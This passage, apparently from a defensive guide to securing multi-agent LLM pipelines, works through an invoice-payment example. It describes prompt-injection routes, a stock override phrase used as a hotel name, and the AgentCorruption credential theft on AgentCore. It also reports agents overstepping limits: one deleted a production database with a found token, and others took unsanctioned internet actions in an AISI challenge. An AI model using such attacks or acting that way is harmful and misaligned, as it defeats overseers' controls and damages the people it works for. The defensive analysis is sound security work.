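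The orchestrator remains the most dangerous agent for an attacker to control, because it can instruct the other five and, through them, use the mailbox, the ledger and the bank. Injected text cannot easily reach the orchestrator when it receives only codes, but tampered software, a model with a hidden trigger or a hijacked configuration tool could still compromise it.

A developer could remove most of this risk by replacing the orchestrator with an ordinary program, which would reduce the number of free-text pairs to zero. A language model has little to decide when the input is one of eight codes and the order of the steps rarely changes. Reid and colleagues recommend considering a fixed workflow before using an autonomous agent. But the pipeline could no longer handle a job in a way nobody had planned, such as sending the web researcher back with a different question.

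### Long chains

A developer who keeps free text and relies on the number of agents an attack has to get through has less protection if those agents share a model, as in the earlier example of a chain. If each of four handovers passes an attack on with probability 0.5 (an illustrative figure), the attack reaches the payer about 6% of the time when the handovers are independent. It reaches the payer 50% of the time when it works on either every copy of the model or none. An even mixture of the two cases gives 28%.

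Even the 6% applies only to a single attempt. An attacker who sends eleven different emails, each with an independent 6.25% chance, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9375¹¹, or 51%. Removing a free-text connection blocks every attempt that depends on it, however many the attacker makes.

Running the agents on different models makes the 6% more plausible, but probably by less than a developer would hope. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The comparison concerned mistakes rather than attacks, so the 60% should not be used in the calculation above, but it is a reason to doubt that different models fail independently. The agents in AI Village came from different companies, and the invented contact list still spread among them.

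Later agents are also poor at catching earlier errors. The same report describes a study by Barrak in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors passed to them.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) provides the simplest test for choosing cuts. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

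- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, which can mean a person's approval or another reliable check.

Meta's main example is an email assistant, and each way of making it comply removes something its user wanted. Without A, it reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it has no access to private data, as in a test environment. To limit C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A company that pays invoices can't give up A or B for the whole pipeline, because bills come from outsiders and payments require access to its bank account, so it has to restrict C with a check before each payment.

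A pipeline can be dangerous even when each of its agents passes the rule. The mail reader has A and B, and the payer has B and C, so both pass. But if the mail reader can write free text to the payer, a supplier's hidden instruction can still get from the inbox to the bank. Meta describes the rule as a way to stop an attack from completing the path from A through B to C, so a developer should test whole paths on the map as well as single agents.

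The rule also helps decide which agents can share a segment. The mail reader has A and B and the web researcher has A and C, so together they would have all three, and a malicious web page could get them to send suppliers' invoices to an attacker. The reviewer and the payer have only B and C between them, so the Rule of Two would let them share a segment. Bookkeeping practice would keep them apart, because the person who approves a payment should not also send it. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, a set of controls for financial institutions, calls for this segregation of duties.

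An account number taken from a stranger's email is harder to classify. On a strict reading it is still an untrustworthy input, so the payer has all three properties and every payment needs approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept a narrower test, in which ordinary code checks that the output cannot carry an instruction, for example by confirming that it is a number. This test keeps more of the automation but does not protect against a false number.

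Meta allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session, provided the change is one-way. The web researcher could browse first, then lose its internet connection, and only then read the company's supplier records. A hidden instruction from a web page would still be in the researcher's context, but the researcher would have no way to send the records out. The instruction could still distort the researcher's report.

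### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each of their six patterns gives up some generality.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
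|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It cannot handle requests that are not on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside data | Data cannot change the next step, but can change what a step contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The task has to divide by document, and a document can falsify its own answer |
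| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | The planner cannot react to the text, which may still contain false information |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | The program has to anticipate what it will find, and data can still alter the content of its output |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The answer cannot take account of how the user put the request |

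The divided invoice pipeline is closest to the dual LLM pattern. In the full pattern, the model that reads an email stores the account number under a label. The planning model can output "pay the account stored under this label" without receiving the number, and ordinary code fills in the number when the payment goes out.

How much functionality a pattern removes depends on the application. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess ten applications by argument rather than measurement. They expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little from planning in advance, because a message's content should rarely determine which steps to take. A database assistant loses more, because if its model cannot see the results of a query, it cannot check whether they answer the user's question.

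Limiting an agent to a few harmless-looking tools is not enough. For example, a file assistant that has committed to using only the commands for finding and moving files can still find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

*Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, reports that no mainstream agent software had adopted the dual LLM pattern. Developers who want that separation may therefore have to build it themselves, which adds to the cost.

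### Government and industry guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, is the most restrictive of these sources. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers hardly qualifies, so a company that followed the advice would let agents prepare payments but have a person or an ordinary program send them. The divided pipeline would lose very little from this change, because the payer's job is to carry out an approval that arrives in fixed fields.

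The guidance uses the example of a customer support system to show why dividing by function matters. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component that the organisation never properly reviewed. The support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and poor segmentation lets the attacker move to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions, strict controls on each handover, and separate domains for high-risk agents.

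Reid and colleagues also suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate risk, and adding a person when the stakes are high. They recommend varying the agents' models and prompts, and hiding each agent's first answer from the others, because three reviewers running on the same model would add little assurance.

Besides a matrix of permitted communications like the one above, FINOS recommends separate containers, databases, encryption keys and credentials for each type of agent, and mutual authentication between agents. Authentication proves which agent sent a message, but a hijacked mail reader would still pass because its identity is valid. FINOS acknowledges that its controls may slow a pipeline down, take more work to run and hinder agents that need to share data.

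CISA offers a procedure but no rule about what to separate. An organisation chooses something to segment, identifies everything it depends on, selects a policy, then tests and deploys it. CISA suggests that beginners might start with whatever is easiest and move on to critical systems once they have experience, which suits an agency with thousands of systems. OpenAI's advice to start with the agents that could do the most harm makes more sense for a pipeline of six agents, where the path to the bank is plainly the one to cut first.

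CISA's most useful suggestion for agents is a trial period in which the new policy reports violations without blocking them. This can uncover forgotten connections, such as a monthly report that reads the ledger. But a three-week trial would miss a task that runs only at the end of the year, and the boundary doesn't stop an attacker during the trial.

### When there are too many segments

Every extra segment adds work. Six agents form 30 ordered pairs that each need a decision, and twelve form 132. CISA warns that fine-grained segments are hard to develop and maintain, while coarse ones are easier to manage but may need more monitoring and protection inside them. McKerchar says that pilot projects fail when agents are too constrained to be useful, and that keeping lists of permitted connections up to date is a burden. OpenAI says that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people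 toward less governed alternatives.

Perhaps more often, people keep the system and ask for exceptions. Suppose the accounts staff complain that suppliers' explanations of unusual invoices get lost, so the developer adds a comments field to the mail reader's messages to the reviewer. A month later the staff complain that the code "rejected" gives no reason, so the developer lets the reviewer send the orchestrator a sentence of explanation.

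Both requests are reasonable, and granting them raises the number of free-text pairs only from 5 to 7, still far below 30. But a hidden instruction in an email can now pass from the mail reader to the reviewer, then to the orchestrator, and from there to any agent in the pipeline. The mail reader, which could instruct no other agents before these changes, can again instruct all five.

The developer would find the problem by repeating the search after each change, but not by counting connections. The developer could meet both requests safely by adding a dozen specific rejection codes and showing the supplier's comments to an employee instead of an agent. The employee would have more to read, so this works only while unusual invoices are rare. If they become common, the company may do better to merge two low-risk segments than to keep adding exceptions around the payer.

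## Separate credentials for each agent and a check before each action

Restricting which agents can message each other achieves little if one agent's credentials also give it control of the others. In October 2026 Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, published an attack that exploited such credentials on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud platform for running agents. AgentCore ran each agent in its own virtual machine, but the permissions in a default execution role let the researchers get from one hijacked agent to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region (a geographic group of Amazon data centres).

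### One role for a whole region

*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains how the attack of the same name began. The researchers built a simple agent with a tool for making web requests. In the chat window, they asked it to fetch a page from an internal address and send the result to their own server, and it did. The address belonged to the metadata service, which supplies each virtual machine with temporary credentials for its agent's role. The researchers obtained credentials in the same way from an agent with a tool for running system commands.

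The credentials also worked outside Amazon's platform, so the researchers could use them from their own computer. The role determined what they could do with them.

| What the default role allowed | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| Listing log groups | Found every agent and memory store in the region |
| Reading any container image | Downloaded other agents' source code and anything else in their images |
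| Invoking any agent | Called internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| Listing users, sessions and events | Read private conversations |
| Creating and deleting events | Altered conversation histories and long-term memory |
| Fetching stored secrets and keys | Obtained credentials for connected services |

According to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, all code inside one of these virtual machines acts with the identity of the attached role. Text in a chat window and an ordinary web tool were therefore enough to steal credentials without breaking out of the virtual machine.

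Cornelißen considers only this first step new, because cloud teams have known the rest of the pattern for years. If the role had covered only the one agent's resources, the damage would have been limited to that agent.

Zenity's account of the disclosure runs over nine months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports the access to the metadata service |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the breadth of the default role |
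| 14 February | AgentCore moves to a stricter version of the metadata service, which all newly deployed agents use |
| 25 February | Amazon says it is working on the cause, but the role stays the same |
| 12 April | Amazon closes the first report as "informative" |
| 22 June | Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
| 29 September | Zenity finds the role much narrower |
| 8 October | Zenity publishes |

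The stricter metadata service makes a caller obtain a session token before requesting credentials, which makes the theft harder but not necessarily impossible. The narrower role matters more because it no longer lets an agent invoke other agents, read private conversations or open the store of secrets. Amazon made this change more than five months after the report about the role, but Zenity does not know exactly when.

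Amazon disputes that this was a vulnerability. A spokesperson told two news sites that the research described "expected and documented behavior". It is true that nothing malfunctioned, but a developer who accepted the default could easily have assumed that separate virtual machines kept the agents separate. Amazon eventually removed the most dangerous permissions.

Unit 42 had reported a similar problem to Amazon on 17 November 2025, five weeks before Zenity's first report, and published its findings in April 2026. It had examined AgentCore's starter toolkit, a command-line program that sets up an agent and automatically creates an execution role for it. That role used wildcards, which grant a permission on every resource of a type instead of one named resource.

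Unit 42 showed how an attacker could combine these permissions. The role could read any agent's memory, but an attacker first needed the memory store's identifier, which is hard to guess. The role could also download any agent's container image, which contained the identifier in a file. The attacker could therefore get the identifier from the image and use it to read or poison the agent's memory.

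The role could also invoke every code interpreter in the account. Interpreters have their own roles, so a hijacked agent could look for a more privileged interpreter and use it as a confused deputy, running code with the interpreter's permissions. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* later reproduced the cross-agent attacks as a test that the company offers its customers.

Amazon's security team told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles have a "flat permission structure" and "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to the documentation, but this did not change the permissions. Developers who had already deployed agents would have had little reason to go back and read it.

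Credentials will probably keep leaking by other routes. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* that two separate vulnerabilities in AgentCore's software development kit could let attackers run commands in its sandboxes and access credentials. Each leak is worth closing, but a narrow role limits the damage from leaks that nobody has found yet.

### One identity for each agent

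The remedy starts with a separate identity and execution role for each agent, which the divided invoice pipeline already has. Each role should permit only the actions the agent's task requires, so the mail reader may read the invoice mailbox but not send or delete mail. A list of the services agents normally use can help a developer write such a role. According to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime*, an AgentCore agent ordinarily contacts only the service that runs the model, AgentCore itself, and the logging and monitoring services.

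Separate identities fail if an agent can get and use a credential that isn't its own. NHI Mgmt Group's *System prompts are not security controls in AI agent governance* describes how a coding agent at the company PocketOS, with no attacker involved, found a token with excessive permissions and used it to delete a production database in nine seconds. Each new credential must also be replaced after a breach, and an intruder got into Cloudflare through four that staff had missed. A developer therefore needs an inventory of where each credential is stored and which agent uses it.

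The system that issues identities needs at least as much protection as the most powerful agent. Datadog Security Labs found that in Microsoft's identity system for agents, an attacker who takes over an Agent ID Administrator account can add a credential to an agent's blueprint, the template behind its identity. The attacker can then act as that agent. Elastic describes a similar danger in AgentCore, where someone allowed to create resources and attach roles can attach a powerful role to a new resource and use it. None of the six invoice agents should be allowed to create agents, attach roles or issue credentials.

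Checking each role on its own can miss a dangerous combination. Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) reports a claim by the security company Skyhawk that its software started with low privileges and took full control of a customer's Amazon cloud organisation, using only permissions the customer had deliberately granted. Skyhawk did not name the customer, so outsiders cannot check the claim, but the mechanism is plausible because Unit 42's attack also depended on combining two permissions. Searching the pipeline's map can reveal such combinations, provided the map includes every permission.

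A fixed role suits the mail reader, whose job hardly varies, but it suits a general-purpose agent less well. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that an agent may need to read a database for one task and change a deployment system for the next. A permanent role that covers both tasks gives the agent more access than either one needs.

### Short-lived credentials and narrowing delegation

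Temporary credentials can match the length of a task more closely, because the system issues them when a job starts and they expire soon after it should have finished. Expiry helps most against a thief who copies a credential and tries it later, but it does little against a fast attacker. The credentials stolen in AgentCorruption lasted only hours, which was long enough to plant instructions in other agents' memories that would remain after the credentials expired. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to two clusters within a second.

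Another option is to keep the real credential away from the agent. An author at SANS proposed a design called the Credential Broker for Agents, in which a separate service stores the credentials. In the invoice pipeline, a small program outside the payer's virtual machine would hold the bank credential. The payer would send payment requests to that program, which would contact the bank. An attacker who hijacked the payer could make requests for as long as they controlled it, but could not steal the bank credential from it.

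Agents also pass authority to one another. Under the rule behind the *Bounded Agents* result, no delegation step may widen what the recipient can do. A developer can enforce this with a token service, a program that exchanges one token for another. An internet standard, RFC 8693, defines the exchange, but the developer has to configure the service so that every exchange narrows the authority. In simplified notation:

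scope(new token) = scope(old token) ∩ scope(recipient's role)

Suppose the accounts system opens a job and issues a token for one email, one purchase order and one new invoice entry. The ledger clerk agent's role covers every purchase order but no mail. When the clerk exchanges the job's token for its own, the new token covers only what both the job and the role allow, which is the one order and the one new entry. The database must refuse any request without a job token, because otherwise a hijacked clerk could fall back on its wider role.

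Under this rule, authority can only narrow, so the payer can receive the right to pay only from a component that already has it. If the orchestrator had that right, anyone who hijacked it could make payments too. The token service should therefore give the right directly to the payer, after the reviewer has approved the job.

It also helps to track whose authority a request uses. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime with IBM Verify, HashiCorp Vault, MCP Server*, a post on a personal blog, shows one way to do this in a system for clinicians. The design separates the identities of the application, the person using it and the program doing the work, and a different system checks each one. A database can then tell a request made for a particular clinician from one the agent made on its own behalf, a distinction Hardy's compiler could not make.

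### Tokens for one task

A job token is much safer to pass around if it permits only one specific action. For the payer, it could contain the job number, the action "pay", the supplier number, the amount, an expiry time and a single-use random number. The token service signs these fields together, so the signature no longer matches if a hijacked payer changes €480 to €4,800. If the payer presents the same token again, the checking program finds the random number in its list of used ones and refuses the request.

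Many systems sign tokens with HMAC, which combines the token's contents with a secret key to produce a short code. The checking program repeats the calculation and compares the results, so it needs the same key. Anyone who takes over that program can therefore forge tokens. Public-key signatures avoid this by using one key to sign and another to check.

With either method, a valid signature proves that someone with the signing key produced the token and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the company should make the payment.

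### A policy check that ignores explanations

The policy check should make that decision and refuse anything its rules do not explicitly allow. It should receive the requested action and its details but no other text written by a model, not even the reviewer's reasons. Otherwise, an attacker could influence the outcome with a note such as "urgent, the finance director has already agreed". The amount and account number in the request also come from a model, so the check compares them with the company's own records.

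A developer might instead write the rules into the agents' prompts or ask a second model to enforce them. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Amazon and SANS regard prompt instructions as suggestions and refusal by default as the actual control. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that, to support this view, Amazon's cloud chief Matt Garman told the company's annual conference in December 2026 that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The exact figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, if errors are independent and any single one ruins the job.

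Garman was introducing AWS Greenlight, a product that applies automated reasoning, a form of mathematical proof, to the rules for agents. A proof can show that a check follows its rules for every possible request, which testing cannot do, but not that the company wrote the right rules.

Ordinary code is also easier to test than a model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says models need behavioural tests, deliberate attacks and continuous monitoring because their output is probabilistic and updates can change it. A policy check always gives the same answer if the request and the records are the same, so a developer can rerun the same test payments after each change.

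### The four-agent experiment

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of these mechanisms so far. The pipeline had a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. The supervisor was ordinary code that called the other three in a fixed order. The validator had a job similar to that of the reviewer in the invoice pipeline, and it ran on the same Gemma 4 model as the researcher. The executor could change a real database containing the headers of 1,000 emails from the former energy company Enron.

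The team wrote 60 tasks covering 13 types of action and labelled 36 safe and 24 unsafe. They ran each task with three random seeds (numbers that initialise a model's random choices), giving 180 trials for each combination of attack and defence.

They tried two attacks. In "memory poisoning", they replaced the validator with a program that approved everything without consulting the model. In "agent hijacking", the researcher agent retrieved a document that falsely claimed another agent had already approved the task, and the real validator read the researcher agent's summary.

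The defence, called authorization, had two parts. The executor required a signed, single-use token for the specific task, and a separate policy check decided whether the action was allowed. The attacker in these tests had the signing key, so it could produce valid tokens.

The team calculated the unsafe action rate over all the unsafe tasks, and used three other measures:

- The **judgment bypass rate** is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the validator's review was skipped or gave a wrong approval.
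- The **false-blocking rate** is the share of safe tasks that the pipeline refused.
- The **legitimate completion rate** is the share of safe tasks that went through, or 100% minus the false-blocking rate.

| Attack | Authorization | Unsafe action rate | Judgment bypass rate | False-blocking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
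| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

Under memory poisoning, every unsafe task reached the database when the system had no authorization check. With the check, no unsafe task did, even though the validator was just as compromised. A tester who counted only harmful actions would have missed that the validator's review had stopped working.

Safin and colleagues then tested each part of the defence alone. The policy check gave the same results as both parts together, but the token gave the same results as no defence, because the attacker could sign a token for anything. Tokens may still stop an attacker who lacks the key, but the team did not test that case.

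Some of these results follow almost directly from the design. A forged approval always succeeds when nothing checks it, and the team's compromised validator never reviewed anything, so its bypass rate had to be 100%. In the main tests, the policy also copied the labels used for scoring. The 0% therefore shows that the executor enforced the policy and that the attacker found no way around it in this pipeline, but not that the policy could recognise an unsafe action by itself.

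To address this, the team wrote a second policy without using the labels. It listed the permitted actions and the resources each could affect, and the unsafe action rate stayed at 0%. But the same group wrote the tasks and both policies, and the second policy matched the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment therefore included no harmful requests that the rules allowed, while a real company may receive some.

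### Safe work that gets blocked

The hijacking attack caused no unsafe actions even with authorization off, so it provides no evidence that authorization helps against injected text. The attack made the validator refuse about half of the safe tasks, apparently because an unexplained claim of approval looked suspicious. Authorization did not cause the fall in refusals from 59.3% to 49.1%, because it can only refuse actions the validator has already approved. Results also varied so much between seeds that the 95% confidence interval around the 49.1% runs from 28.1% to 70.0%.

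Safin and colleagues reduced the problem by adding an "observer" between the researcher and the validator. The observer was another call to the same model, instructed to remove claims that someone had already approved the task or that it needed no further review. It could not approve or block anything.

It removed the false claim in 97.2% of hijacked trials. False blocking fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, and legitimate completion rose from 50.9% to 92.6%. The judgment bypass rate rose from 0% to 4.2%, or 3 of 72 unsafe trials. Safin and colleagues think the validator had been rejecting tasks out of general suspicion, and made a few mistakes once it began to judge each task on its merits. The policy check blocked all the mistakes.

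An attacker could disrupt the invoice pipeline this way without stealing anything. Suppose a hijacked web researcher added a false approval to the records of 200 genuine invoices. At the rates in the experiment, the reviewer would refuse about 98 of them without the observer and about 15 with it. Suppliers would complain, and the staff might well respond by loosening the checks. A typed message format with no field for approvals would remove the false claim without another model.

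The observer's figures probably overstate its reliability. It correctly classified all 60 clean and 60 hijacked inputs in a separate comparison, but Safin and colleagues attribute this to how obvious the false claims were. They warn against assuming the same performance against an attacker who adapts. They also note that they used only one model, one software framework and one arrangement of agents, and tested the two parts of authorization separately with a single seed. Observing no unsafe actions in a few dozen attempts also doesn't establish that the failure rate is zero. The finding about the policy check should generalize better than the false-blocking figures, because the check never reads the retrieved document, so the document's persuasiveness doesn't affect it.

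### Protecting the payer

In the invoice pipeline, the last step before the bank uses these parts together. Suppose the reviewer approves €4,800 for supplier 208 under job 4471.

1. The token service confirms that the approval came from the reviewer and that job 4471 is open, then gives the payer a token for that supplier and amount. It expires in ten minutes.
2. The payer sends a payment request, with the token, to the program that holds the bank credential.
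3. That program passes the request to the policy check, which applies the rules below.
4. If every rule allows the payment, the program marks the token as used and then contacts the bank. Marking it first prevents two simultaneous requests from using the same token.

| Rule | Where the check gets its information |
|---|---|
| The token is valid, unused and matches the request | The token service |
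| The account number is the supplier's approved one | The supplier file, which no agent can edit |
| An open purchase order covers the amount | The purchasing department's records |
| The company has not already paid this invoice | The log of completed payments |
| The amount is below €10,000, or an employee has approved it | The company's approval system |

If a hijacked mail reader substitutes an attacker's account number, the check against the supplier file now blocks the payment. If a hijacked payer changes the amount, the payment fails because the token no longer matches. An attacker with the signing key can make tokens for any amount, but still cannot pay an unapproved account or exceed a purchase order. The purchase order limit would offer no protection if the ledger clerk could edit the purchase orders.

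The rules don't stop a harmful payment that satisfies all of them. For example, a consultant who is an approved supplier with an open purchase order for €30,000 could send three invoices of €9,500 for work they never did. Each invoice is below €10,000, the total fits within the order, and the money goes to the approved account. A careful reviewer might ask for evidence of the work, but a hijacked one approves all three invoices, and the policy check allows the €28,500 in payments.

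The company could also limit the loss by requiring an employee's approval once unattended payments to a supplier reached €10,000 in a week. The first invoice would still go through, but the second would wait for approval. Requiring the employee who ordered the work to confirm its completion would stop the first invoice too, provided that employee is honest and checks. Either rule would delay some genuine payments.

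Outside accounting, such rules can be much harder to write. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to contribute malicious code to a public software project, and there was also a campaign to persuade a maintainer to approve a change. The sandbox worked as designed, but according to Bhushan, the agents could do more than anyone intended, so no control stopped them. A policy check can compare a payment's amount and recipient with an order, but a message to a stranger has no such record, so the check can do little except allow or refuse the recipient.

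## Restricting messages and shared memory

A policy check in front of the bank can stop a false payment, but it does not protect the agents that come before it. A hijacked mail reader can still mislead the reviewer or leave a false note in shared memory for another agent to read later. Four methods restrict how one agent's text can affect another. From weakest to strongest, they are filters that look for malicious text, typed messages, quarantined models that read untrusted text but cannot act, and information-flow control. Under information-flow control, each piece of data is labeled with its origin, and ordinary code refuses actions that depend on data labeled untrusted.

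### Filters

A filter inspects or rewrites text before an agent reads it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several variants. DataFilter uses a separately trained model to delete instructions from a document, while "spotlighting" marks or encodes untrusted text so that the agent's model can identify its source.

Developers can add such defences to an existing pipeline without redesigning it, and they help. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that GuardAgent, a second model that watches the agents' behaviour, cut the average success rate of attacks from 69.3% to 27.5%. The observer in the four-agent experiment did better, but it was tested against a false claim that nobody had tried to disguise.

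But an attacker can keep rewording an attack until a filter misses it. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) therefore removed free text from the channel instead of filtering it.

### Typed messages between agents

In their experiments, a user's assistant arranges a trip, a home or an insurance policy with an outside company's agent, which may be hostile. A "language converter" between the two handles each incoming message in three steps:

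1. A language model turns the message into predefined fields, such as the price per night.
2. Ordinary code deletes any field that is not on the list and any value of the wrong type.
3. The code replaces names with placeholders, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the assistant as "hotel_3".

The model in the first step reads hostile text and may follow instructions in it, so the protection comes from the other two steps, which use no model. A second firewall makes the user's data less precise before the assistant receives it, for example by replacing a home address with a region.

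Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the design on 864 attacks. With GPT-5, the two firewalls together cut the success rate of security attacks, which manipulate what the assistant does, from 60.4% to 3.4%, and the success rate of privacy attacks from 84.7% to 10.2%. In the travel tests, the converter alone cut the success rate of security attacks from 55.3% to 1.1%.

The assistants completed about as much of their work with both firewalls as without them. Under security attacks in the travel tests, the share of required goals met rose from 95.4% to 97.0% for GPT-5 when the firewalls were added, but fell from 90.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each firewall adds one short model call per turn, and the code that checks the fields takes less than a millisecond.

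About three quarters of the remaining security failures involved steering the user's choices, mostly in insurance. The outside agent offered a valid product that the user did not need, in a message that fit the format. Invented prices and ratings also fit the format. Abdelnabi and colleagues add that a false offer may become harder to doubt once the converter has removed the pushy language around it.

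### One invoice through the pipeline

Suppose someone posing as supplier 208 emails the invoice pipeline to request €4,800 against purchase order 7315, payable to a new bank account. In hidden text at the bottom, the sender claims that the finance director has approved the invoice and tells the payer to send the money at once.

| In the email | What the mail reader passes on | What the code checks |
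|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name and address | Supplier number 208 | The number is on the company's list |
| Supplier's invoice reference | A placeholder | The code keeps the original, to detect duplicates |
| Amount | 4,800.00 euros | It is a positive number with two decimal places |
| Purchase order | 7315 | The order exists and is open |
| New bank account | The account number | The length and check digits are valid |
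| Claim of approval | Nothing | No field can hold it |
| Instruction to pay at once | Nothing | No field can hold it |

The hidden text may well have compromised the mail reader. The mail reader can still enter a wrong amount or supplier number, but it cannot pass the instruction on to the reviewer or the payer.

The false account number gets through because it belongs to a real account and has the correct length and check digits. Only the policy check stops the payment, by comparing the account number with the supplier file.

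This comparison works only if the supplier file is independent of the email. If the web researcher checked the new account number against a website named in the email, the attacker would have supplied both account numbers. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so an employee should confirm the change by calling the telephone number already on file.

The developer could also drop the account field and always pay the account on file. However, keeping the field lets the developer spot a mismatch, which gives early warning of fraud or a genuine change of account.

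### CaMeL: planning before reading

Typed messages control what leaves the mail reader. They do not stop it from misusing its own tools, which is why the dual LLM pattern gives the model that reads untrusted text no tools at all. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on that pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
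2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an email, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns the fact in a set structure.
4. The interpreter stores the fact in a variable, with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, policy functions examine the tool, the values and their records, and allow or refuse the call.

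For an invoice, the plan might be to extract the amount, look up the purchase order and pay the supplier if the two match. The email can affect whether they match, but it cannot add a step that sends the ledger to a stranger. The records of origin address a separate risk, that an attacker who cannot change the plan may still corrupt the values in it.

Other researchers have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup, which may have lowered its score.

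A fixed plan gives little protection if it tells the agent to follow a document's instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a user asking the agent to read a file and do what it says. With the policy functions switched off, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a loop that could run an instruction for any tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions. Switching the policies on blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

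An invoice is also a request for payment, so the company's instruction to the pipeline should name the records that determine whether to pay and whom. It should never amount to "pay what this email says".

CaMeL also uses more computation than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. A filter called the Sanitizer used about half the undefended agent's input tokens and 2.67 times its output tokens. For agents that operate a computer's screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a total cost of $5.40 for five attempts at each of 17 tasks, or $11.57 with one added consistency check. These costs are small compared with a €4,800 invoice, but they matter for an agent that handles thousands of trivial requests.

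Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the plan before any tool runs. Their program translates the plan into a set of states and possible steps, and a model checker (a program that examines every path through them) tests it against rules such as this one:

AG( send_money ⇒ ¬( recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted ) )

AG means "at every point on every path". The rule forbids any plan that could send money when either the recipient or the amount depends on untrusted data. It would reject an invoice plan that pays the amount in the email and accept one that pays the amount on the purchase order. If a plan breaks the rule, the checker returns the offending path, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

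### FIDES: labels that follow the data

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan for data it hasn't seen. FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the model choose each step after the previous one, as an ordinary agent does, and uses labels to limit what it may do next. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When an agent combines values *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both are, and

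readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If accounts and purchasing may read one file, and accounts and management may read another, only accounts may read a summary of both. FIDES applies the labels as follows:

1. Code around each tool labels the data that the tool returns.
2. If a value has a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
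3. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it.
4. If the model opens the variable, the whole conversation takes on its label.
5. Before an action with consequences, ordinary code checks the labels and refuses the action if they break the policy.

A policy can also depend on how much information an answer can carry. For example, it might accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but refuse a sentence. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their main tests, so those results do not show how well it works.

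They ran the tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack counts below leave out cases that they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly.

| Agent | Successful attacks, all tasks | Banking tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 98.8% |
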